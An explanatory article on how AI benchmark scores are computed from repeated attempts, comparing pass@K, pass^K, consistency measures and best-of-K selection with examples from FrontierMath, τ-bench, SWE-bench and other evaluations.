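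Past results were thus a good guide to which problems GPT-5.2 Pro would solve, since it solved 85% of the previously solved problems and 11% of the rest. But they were a poor guide to its total score, which was 31%, more than the 27% that all earlier models had solved between them. It solved six more problems than the previous record holder, a net gain of two previously solved problems and four that no model had solved before. Epoch AI proposes treating gains on previously solved problems as better reliability and gains on the others as new capability, which would make most of this improvement new capability.

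When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the top score was about 5%, and models had solved three problems in total. By March 2026, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 alone had a pass@10 of 38%. The June revision removed seven problems from Tier 4 and corrected 12. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, the Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

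Single-run scores are now almost as high as the pooled count. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which collects Epoch AI's results, lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Scores this high leave little for pass@K to add. They don't contradict the October 2025 ceiling, which applied to the models of that time, but it would have been badly wrong as a forecast of where AI would stall.

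### Users and attackers who can try again

Pass@K describes the chance of getting a result for someone who can retry and recognise a success. A programmer with a good test suite can stop at the first attempt that passes, and so may not need all K. On a task with $p$ = 0.3, a limit of five attempts gives an 83% chance of success and uses 2.8 attempts on average.

The same reasoning applies to someone trying to break into a computer system, who needs only one working exploit and can easily recognise it because it gives access. Reporting only pass@1 would understate the risk of a break-in. The right K depends on the defences, though, since failed attempts can set off alarms or get an account closed.

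OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports one-attempt and four-attempt scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Allowing four attempts thus eliminated 93% of Astra's failures but only 29% of Sol's. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. Most of its failures must have been on tasks that it almost never solves, where retrying would be of little use to an attacker.

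A score computed with the benchmark's answer key reflects what a user would get only if the user could also recognise the right answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, describing pass@K as the result when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best answer.

Some tasks come with a checker that anyone can use. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. There is no answer key, and a lucky guess can't pass the computer's check.

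GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the official run, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 each. Epoch AI then ran more attempts with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's setup.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
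| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run solved only the two problems that the model solves every time. Repeated attempts solved three more, each by proving or disproving a significant result that mathematicians had not settled. One correct proof is enough in mathematics, so the number of attempts before it hardly matters.

Those extra solutions were expensive. The official run cost roughly $20,000, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, including 172 failed attempts at the other 63 problems. Epoch AI keeps the official score at 3% and doesn't count the five solutions as a benchmark result, because the budgets, setups and numbers of attempts varied. The 7% isn't a pass@K score either, because pass@K requires a single value of K.

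### Guessing and shortcuts

Pass@K is nearly useless on multiple-choice tests. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question is wrong with probability 0.75, so the expected score after K independent guesses is

$$1-0.75^K$$

Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions would score 25% with one attempt, 68% with four and 90% with eight. A model that always answers half the questions correctly and guesses the rest would score 62.5% on pass@1 and 95% on pass@8, which is only five points above random guessing. The problem is worse for true-or-false questions, where random guessing reaches 94% with four attempts.

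Epoch AI limits its argument to benchmarks where random guessing scores close to zero. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated exact expressions, so even hundreds of random guesses would rarely include the right one. For tests with fewer possible answers, an evaluator could publish the score from random guessing at the same K, but on a four-option test that score is already about 90% at K = 8, which leaves only 10 points to distinguish models.

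Models can also reach a correct answer without doing the work the problem is meant to require. 量子位 reports that the three Tier 4 solutions that existed at the benchmark's launch relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a new problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about. A larger K gives a model more chances to find such shortcuts. This doesn't matter to a user who only needs the answer, but it weakens the claim that a model has the right ideas if it succeeds once.

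### When retries fail together

The formula $1-(1-p)^K$ assumes that attempts are independent, but they can share a prompt, a cached result or a broken tool. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when $p$ varies with such a shared condition, the true pass@K is no higher than the formula gives for the average $p$.

Suppose an agent depends on a search tool that is down half the days. Its chance of solving a task is 0.6 when the tool works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.3. Five attempts on five separate days would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Five attempts on the same day would do so only 49% of the time, because they all fail if the tool is down. An evaluator who spreads the attempts over many days would therefore overstate the success rate for a user who retries immediately. The unbiased estimator can't correct for this, so the attempts have to be collected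 under the conditions in which the user would retry.

Applying the formula to a benchmark's average score causes a similar error, because tasks differ in difficulty. The four example tasks have a pass@1 of 42.5%, from which the formula gives a pass@5 of 94%. The correct value is 66.6%, since no number of attempts helps with the task that has $p$ = 0. An evaluator therefore needs the results for each task, not just a published pass@1, to work out pass@K.

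Some sampling methods deliberately make attempts dependent on one another. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) spreads a batch of attempts more evenly over a model's possible answers than independent draws would. Choosing any K attempts from a batch of M is then no longer equivalent to drawing a fresh batch of K, so the paper replaces the usual estimator with one that selects only suitably spaced attempts.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cruder mistake of treating the unit tests in one attempt as separate attempts. An agent whose only attempt passes four of ten tests has failed the task, but putting M = 10 and c = 4 into the estimator gives a pass@5 of 97.6%. With two of five tests passed, the result is 100%. In simulated results for three agents, the mistake produced scores of 96% to 98%, while counting whole attempts gave 0% to 12.5%.

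Jiang and colleagues say that current benchmarks make this mistake, but they demonstrate it only in their own framework, CodeBench, and don't name a public leaderboard that makes it. In their small test on real software, a coding agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average over five SWE-bench Verified tasks but solved only one of the five, which shows why the mistake would matter.

They present their corrected metric, reliability@K, as a measure of whether a single attempt will work. It is the ordinary pass@K estimator applied to whole attempts, so at K = 5 an agent with only a 50% chance of solving each task in a single attempt would still score about 97%.

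## Counting a task as solved only if every attempt succeeds

An agent can have a high pass@K and still fail about every other day for someone who gives it one task each morning. People who rely on an agent daily need it to succeed each time, so they want a score that falls when success is erratic. The metric pass^K, read "pass hat K", counts a task only if all K attempts at it succeed:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^K$$

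For the four example tasks and K = 5, this gives

$$\frac{0.9^5+0.6^5+0.2^5+0}{4}=\frac{0.590+0.078+0.000+0}{4}=16.7\%$$

Most of that comes from the task with $p$ = 0.9, and even that task has only a 59% chance of five successes in a row. The next table shows pass^K for agents with the same success probability on every task. Twenty attempts is about one per working day for a month.

| Success probability | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 20 |
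|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 66% | 43% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 96% | 92% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98% |

An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To reach 90% on pass^8, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time on every task.

### Estimating pass^K

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the metric together with an unbiased estimator. If $c$ of the M attempts at a task succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of K attempts that contain only successes, just as the pass@K estimator counts sets that contain only failures:

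$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}K}=\frac{\binom{c}{K}}{\binom{M}{K}}$$

A task with fewer than K successes scores zero. In the invented results for the four tasks, the model succeeded 5, 3, 1 and 0 times in five attempts. For K = 3, the estimates are 10/10, 1/10, 0 and 0, which average 27.5%, compared with a true value of 23.8%. For K = 5, only task A scores above zero and the average is 25%, well above the true 16.7%, because five attempts are too few to show that the model sometimes fails task A.

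The shortcut $(c/M)^K$ is too high on average. For a task with $p = 0.6$ and five attempts, it averages 30% for $K = 3$, while the true value is 21.6%.

### Results on customer service and hospital records

τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow company policy while it looks up and changes records. The grader compares the final database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

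In 2024, GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models tested, solved an average of 61% of the 115 retail tasks per attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks almost every time. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the agent faced a differently worded conversation on each attempt. A successor, Barres and Dong's *τ²-Bench* (2025), adds a telecoms setting in which the customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer in using them.

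*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. It tests agents that answer questions by querying a database of hospital records. Its 2,016 questions come in pairs, and one question in each pair has an answer in the records. The other is the same question with one condition changed so that the records no longer support an answer, and the agent must say so and give evidence. The table shows the results of four runs per model.

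| Model | Solved at least once (pass@4) | Solved every time (pass^4) | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 58.3% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 44.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.5% | 5.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4% | 0.4% | 8.0% |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 are almost level on pass@4 but 14 points apart on pass^4. Part of that gap may come from the settings. GPT-5.4 ran four times at its default settings, while the other models ran twice at temperature 0 and twice at 0.6. The other models' scores therefore combine two configurations and don't measure the reliability of either one.

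### Measuring consistency separately from ability

A low pass^K can mean that a model always fails most tasks or that it sometimes fails nearly all of them. Some researchers therefore measure consistency separately. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

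$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(p)+E[p(1-p)]}$$

The ICC is 1 if the model solves each task either always or never, and 0 if every task has the same success probability strictly between 0 and 1. The denominator equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average score, so the ICC and the average together determine pass^2:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}2=\mu^2+\text{ICC}\cdot\mu(1-\mu)$$

Mustahsan and colleagues ran models with web search 64 times on each question. They used 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, and all three levels of GAIA, a test for general assistants. The last two columns of the table follow from their averages and ICCs.

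| Test and model | Average score | ICC | Two attempts disagree | Two attempts both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 12% | 57% |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% | 68% |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% | 2% |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 18% | 35% |

On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o and more likely to answer the same question correctly twice, but it was less consistent as measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises, which would count against GPT-5 here. Most users would care more about how often the model answers correctly both times.

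The ICC can also mislead in the other direction, rising when a model's answers become less consistent. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-5's ICC was double GPT-4o's, which the paper describes as a large improvement in consistency. Yet two attempts by GPT-5 at the same question disagreed about twice as often as two by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ICC was low mainly because it failed nearly every question, which left little difference between questions to measure. A stable estimate of the ICC also takes many runs. On these 26 questions, GPT-4o's estimate was 0.43 after two runs and took about 32 runs to settle near 0.30.

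Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure that doesn't depend on the spread of difficulty:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2\hat p_i-1)^2$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the share of attempts that solved task $i$. A task scores 1 if every attempt has the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed. With the true probabilities, the four example tasks score 0.64, 0.04, 0.36 and 1, for an average of 0.51. Task D scores 1 even though the model never solves it, so this measure is useful only alongside a measure of ability. The measure is also too high on average when there are few attempts. With five attempts at a task with $p$ = 0.5, the average score is 0.2, although the true value is 0.

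They argue for rewarding consistent failure because a company can plan around it. If an agent always fails the same kind of request, the company can send those requests to a person, but it can't do this if the failures vary from run to run. In their example, an airline agent approves the same refund request on three attempts and denies it on two, so it would treat identical customers differently.

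The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task on GAIA and part of τ-bench. Their overall reliability score combined consistency, robustness to changes in the task or its tools, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success. The score rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents ran at temperature 0 where the software allowed it, so they may be less consistent at the settings people normally use.

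### Twelve successes in twelve runs

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, as an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

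In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier network in 3 of 10 attempts. Its pass@10 is therefore 100%, but its pass^2 is only 3/45, or 7%. The difference matters even for an attacker who needs just one success if failed attempts set off alarms.

Twelve successes don't prove that the model never fails. A model that fails one attempt in five would still succeed on all 12 attempts 7% of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that the test had no active defenders, the developers' cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Repeating the test under these same conditions can't show how much they helped the model.

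### How many successes in a row does a user need?

Pass^K depends heavily on K, and the best choice of K is rarely obvious. The consistent model described earlier, which always solves the same half of the tasks, scores 50% for any K. An agent with $p$ = 0.9 on every task would score higher than that up to K = 6 and lower from K = 7. The pass^8 figure from τ-bench and the pass^4 figures from EHR-RobustGym would therefore not be comparable even if the tasks were the same. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing pass^K for every K up to M, which requires no additional attempts.

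A more basic objection is that many users don't need every attempt to succeed. If all failures are equally bad, these users care about the expected number of failures in K uses, $K(1-p)$, which they can calculate from pass@1 alone. Customer service often works this way, because each customer usually makes a request only once. Yao and colleagues themselves reject agent designs that learn from failed attempts, because a real agent has only one chance to serve a customer.

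Pass^K is the better score when one failure spoils the whole series, as with a nightly job that updates the same accounts, where one error would corrupt them. The choice of score also depends on how much people check the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

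### Flawed tasks and unreliable graders

Errors in the benchmark can also lower an agent's pass^K score. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail attempts and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out of their main results.

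If a wrong answer key makes a task impossible, the task scores zero on pass@1, pass@K and pass^K alike. Randomly rejecting correct answers lowers pass^K more than pass@1, because one wrong rejection in K attempts fails the whole task. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, independently each time, a perfect agent would score 98% on pass@1 but only 85% on pass^8. Wrongly accepting answers mainly inflates pass@K. If the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, an agent that never succeeds would score 15% on pass@8 and practically zero on pass^8.

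Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of airline tasks with the 26 sound ones and found that dropping the flawed tasks raised accuracy for all agents but did not reliably improve consistency. This could be because agents failed many of the flawed tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency. Random errors could still affect other benchmarks. EHR-RobustGym uses a language model as its grader, and in τ-bench a mistake by the simulated customer can make the agent fail. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers also make mistakes and that a good agent should cope with them. That reasonably defends the average score, but a developer who sees a low pass^8 still has to read the conversations to learn whose mistakes caused it.

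### Repeating a task is not the same as varying it

An agent can solve the same task every time and still fail when a user words it differently. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents with five rewordings of each task, all with the same meaning, and separately with tools that failed at random. Most models coped well with the tool failures, but models differed substantially in how sensitive they were to rewording. An evaluator could include this sensitivity in pass^K by using a different wording for each of the K attempts.

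Changing the substance of a task can matter even more. In EHR-RobustGym, one question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium exceeded a certain level. The records contain a dose at 09:00, but the high reading came at 10:00, so there is no such dose. Seven large models averaged 62.2% on the answerable questions and 37.9% on the altered versions. A high pass^K on the answerable questions alone would not have revealed this drop.

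The 2026 review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats consistency as one of six dimensions of reliability and warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks and their mix of difficulty. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes came from a single network, and one task is not enough to calculate a new-task standard error.

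## Scoring one answer chosen from K attempts

An evaluator can let a system attempt each task K times and grade only the answer it submits. The argument for this is that a user receives one answer and has no reason to care how many drafts came before it. The system may therefore make any number of attempts if it chooses its answer without access to the answer key. The pass@K metric doesn't meet that condition because it uses the key to identify a correct attempt.

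The model and its selector (the rule or program that picks the answer) count as one system. That system has its own success probability on each task and its own run-to-run noise. An evaluator can estimate the system's pass@1 in the usual way, generating K fresh attempts per task in each run.

Counting submissions also avoids a difficulty with agents that Zhu and Xue (2026) discussed on a forum for users of the proof language Lean. Models used to write each attempt as one block of text, which the evaluator passed to Lean, so K was the number of blocks. An agent can compile a draft proof, read the error messages, revise the draft and decide when to submit, so it is no longer clear what K should count, but the agent still makes only one submission.

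A selector can't submit a correct answer that the model never produced, so pass@K is a ceiling on the score:

$$\text{best-of-}K=\text{pass@}K\times\text{selection accuracy}$$

A case is solvable if at least one of its K attempts is correct. Selection accuracy is the share of solvable cases in which the selector submits a correct attempt. Most of the dispute over this method is about how high that share can go when the selector doesn't have the answer key.

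### When voting helps and when it hurts

The simplest selector submits the most common answer. Researchers often call this method self-consistency and write its score as cons@K or maj@K. The baseline in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) takes four solutions from the model, uses software to group final answers that mean the same thing, and submits the answer from the largest group.

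Suppose again that each task has only one possible wrong answer. For odd K, the correct answer then wins with probability

$$\sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K}\binom{K}{j}p^j(1-p)^{K-j}$$

The table applies this to the four example tasks.

| Task | One attempt | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (p = 0.9) | 90% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| B (p = 0.6) | 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% | 100% |
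| C (p = 0.2) | 20% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| D (p = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **cons@K** | **42.5%** | **43.3%** | **46.2%** | **50%** |
| **pass@K** | **42.5%** | **66.6%** | **74.9%** | **75%** |

Voting helps on tasks A and B, where the right answer is the most common one. On task C, which the model solves only occasionally, voting makes failure nearly certain. With five votes, the loss on C cancels most of the gains on A and B, so the average rises by less than a point.

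Suppose instead that the model's wrong answers on Task C are spread evenly over eight values, each with a probability of 10%. The correct answer, at 20%, is then the most common one and wins almost every large vote, so cons@K approaches 75% instead of 50%. As K grows, voting solves exactly the tasks where the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong answer. Voting should therefore work well when mistakes vary, as arithmetic errors often do, and badly on questions with one tempting wrong answer.

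Adding votes can also raise a score at first and then lower it. If half the tasks in a benchmark have $p$ = 0.8 and half have $p$ = 0.45, again with one wrong answer each, the expected score is 62.5% with one attempt, 67.4% with five votes, about 58% with 101, and 50% in the limit. The score rises first because accuracy improves on the easier tasks faster than it declines on the harder ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, list this behaviour among the known limits of voting. They add that voting needs many samples when a question has many possible answers, and helps little when the answers aren't discrete. For example, two correct programs rarely match line for line, so a vote would count them as different answers.

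### Selectors that judge the answers

Other selectors look at the content of each attempt. A reward model, for example, is trained to score answers, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) notes that training on individual steps has worked better, but that both types need annotated data and are specific to a subject area.

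A developer can avoid that training by asking the model to judge its own attempts. *LLMs as a Jury* calls a model used this way a weak verifier. It instead uses agreement between different models, which can outperform process reward models.

These methods usually give one verdict on a whole answer, although the available evidence may cover only parts of it. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a chart explanation that reads one value correctly but compares two others incorrectly. It proposes checking the claims that could change which answer is chosen.

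For some tasks, a program can accept or reject an attempt, as unit tests do for code and proof checkers do for formal mathematics. The system can then stop at the first attempt that passes and decline to answer if none does.

The label "best-of-K" is incomplete unless the evaluator states how the answer was chosen, because it can describe either a score that a user could obtain or one that requires the answer key.

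### What "Large Language Monkeys" found in 2024

The best-known evidence that selection is the hard part comes from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters attempt mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times each. The share of problems solved at least once, which they call coverage, kept rising over four orders of magnitude of samples. For most models and tasks, the curve roughly followed

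$$\text{pass@}K\approx e^{aK^b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Epoch AI's later runs of FrontierMath tested how far this kind of growth continues.

Brown and colleagues also tried three selectors that don't use the answer key on 128 MATH problems: taking a majority vote, choosing the answer that a reward model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by those scores. They averaged each result over 100 random subsets of the samples. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results with the selector that improved most.

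| Samples per problem | Solved at least once | Solved by the selected answer | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% | 42% |

Taking a hundred times as many samples raised coverage by over 15 points but raised the score of the submitted answer by less than one point. The selectors stopped improving somewhere between 100 and several hundred samples. The model solved the problems added to coverage late perhaps once in a hundred attempts or less, and a correct answer that rare doesn't win a vote.

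The reward model could in principle have found those answers, because the correct attempts usually contained sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to school mathematics problems and judged the reasoning valid in 96, including most of the solutions to problems the model rarely solved. The result therefore reflects the limits of the selectors available in 2024, and better selection may still be possible.

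The paper's headline result for software needs more caution, because it counts an issue as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. The 56% is a pass@250 score, and a programmer with an unfixed bug wouldn't have those tests to pick out a working attempt. The same applies to the paper's cost comparison, in which five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

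In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 122 problems came with Python solutions, and for 35 of them at least one solution listed as correct failed the tests. When a model gets extra attempts at such problems, its score partly reflects the chance of matching a quirk in the grader.

### Perfect selection in Microsoft's 2025 comparison

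*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, Microsoft Research, March 2025) compares the average, majority vote, worst and best of five attempts across nine models and eight tasks. Its "best of 5" is chosen using the answer key, so on pass-or-fail tasks it is pass@5. The table gives the results for three of the models on three of the tests. 3SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

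| Test | Model | Average of five attempts | Perfect selection from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | o1 | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-4o | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 | 76.7% | 90.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek R1 | 73.0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 48.1% | 74.2% |
| 3SAT | o1 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| 3SAT | DeepSeek R1 | 81.3% | 95.2% |
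| 3SAT | GPT-4o | 13.0% | 35.1% |

Perfect selection raised the score of every model, including those already trained to reason at length. Balachandran and colleagues think this suggests that better verifiers could bring large gains. How much of the gain a user could get today depends on the task. A proposed 3SAT solution can be checked by substituting the values, so a few lines of extra code would bring o1 close to the 98.4% it scored with perfect selection. There is no comparably easy way to check an answer to a GPQA science question.

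The GPQA results also show how perfect selection can mislead. GPT-4o's 74.2% is only 3.5 points below the best average score of any model in the study. The researchers infer from this small gap that a conventional model is highly likely to produce a line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's. But five random guesses at these four-option questions would include the right answer 76.3% of the time, so the small gap is not evidence that any of GPT-4o's answers came from good reasoning.

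The Microsoft study cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which selection by the model itself looked more promising. Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own samples, and its score kept improving after the score from majority voting had levelled off.

### Selecting or solving again

A selector can beat the majority vote, though the gain depends heavily on the selector and the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a trained selector with 32 samples per question. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, its selection error was 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for the majority vote. These figures cover only questions with both correct and incorrect samples, since every selector scores the same on the rest. Countdown is a favourable case for any checker, because simple arithmetic shows whether a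 solution reaches the target.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* gives every method the same four samples, so a difference between methods can't come from luckier samples. The vote uses how often each answer appears, while the verifier receives the problem and one solution for each distinct answer, without the counts.

A verifier strong enough to solve the problem may work out its own answer and pick the candidate that matches, rather than judge the candidates it was given. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines this for questions about videos. It scores the verifier strictly on its choice among the candidates and measures how much seeing them adds to what the verifier could do without them.

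In a comparison of five verifiers on the same candidate answers, the weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidates. Whether a verifier beat the majority vote depended first on how close the vote already was to its ceiling, and then on the verifier's strength. Some weak verifiers favored answers based on their position in the list instead of the video. There were still genuine gains, such as on the TempCompass benchmark, where a verifier from a different model beat the majority vote by 7.94 points.

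If a small model generates the answers and a much stronger one chooses among them, the best-of-K score measures the two models together. Readers who take it as a measure of the small model's ability will be badly misled. Evaluators can prevent this by naming the selector and reporting the score the selector gets when it answers the same questions alone.

### Why a faulty checker limits the gain

Even a small error rate in the selector can remove much of the benefit of repeated attempts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured this with a small model that answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each. It simulated selector errors by flipping a chosen share of a perfect checker's verdicts.

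| Selector | Score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 20.9% |
| Majority vote of 32 | 45.5% |
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Checker with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Checker that looks only at the format | 21.3% |

A checker that was right 90% of the time lost more than 40% of the gain from perfect selection. One that was right 70% of the time did much worse than a plain vote. The loss is greatest on hard questions. If only one of 32 answers is correct, a checker with a 10% error rate also accepts about three of the 31 wrong ones. Choosing at random among the accepted answers then finds the right one only about a quarter of the time.

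Stroebl and colleagues explain why more attempts can't repair this. Suppose that the system submits the first attempt to pass, that the checker accepts every correct attempt, and that it also accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones, called false positives. However many attempts the system makes, the probability that the answer it submits is correct can't rise above

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

Extra attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the mix of right and wrong answers among those that pass. With $f$ = 5%, the cap on accuracy is 99% for a task with $p$ = 0.9, 83% for $p$ = 0.2 and 17% for $p$ = 0.01. False rejections do less harm, since the system can usually make another attempt.

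To test this on code, Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem with most of their models. They used the benchmark's original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether solutions were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For several of them, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's score on a single attempt, so even unlimited retries couldn't raise them to that score.

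False positives matter more if submitting a wrong answer is worse than submitting nothing, as it may be when faulty code goes into use. The table applies a checker with $f$ = 5% to the four example tasks. The last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer the checker accepts.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 2.9% | 39.6 |
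| 6 | 65.8% | 10.9% | 54.9 |
| 20 | 69.8% | 21.1% | 48.7 |
| Unlimited | 69.9% | 30.1% | 39.8 |

Six attempts give the best balance. After that, most of the new submissions are wrong answers to task D, which the model never solves, but the checker will eventually accept one of its wrong answers. With no limit on attempts, the balance falls almost to its level with one attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Even when attempts cost nothing, the best K was often below 10, and for a weak model it could be zero if the penalty for errors was high enough.

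Their measurements come from older models and human-written tests, and a minority of problems with poor tests caused much of the effect. Better tests would raise the cap, but the formula still applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. An evaluator who uses the same faulty tests to select and to grade won't see the problem, because the graded score will keep rising with K even after the share of programs that really work stops rising.

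### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker brings $f$ close to zero, and the cap rises to 100% for every problem the model can solve at all. Stroebl and colleagues count such checkers as oracles for this reason. Unlike an answer key, a proof checker is available to users.

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 shows how much this changes the value of a rare success. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 research problems. It published 722 papers with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems, or about 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried, and settled special cases of another 27%. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta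 function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, the first result to rule out zeros in a whole strip of that kind.

The failures don't make the successful proofs less useful, even though 9% would look like a poor score on a benchmark. But the 9% matters to someone who wants to know how likely the model is to make progress on a new problem. OpenAI gave no success rate when it published ten earlier proofs, each of which cost less than $2,000 in computation. Willison (2026) pointed out at the time that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

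The 9% isn't a pass@K score with a large K, since most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, but the zeta function result came from a different procedure. The selection was mainly across problems, as OpenAI tried many questions and published the successes.

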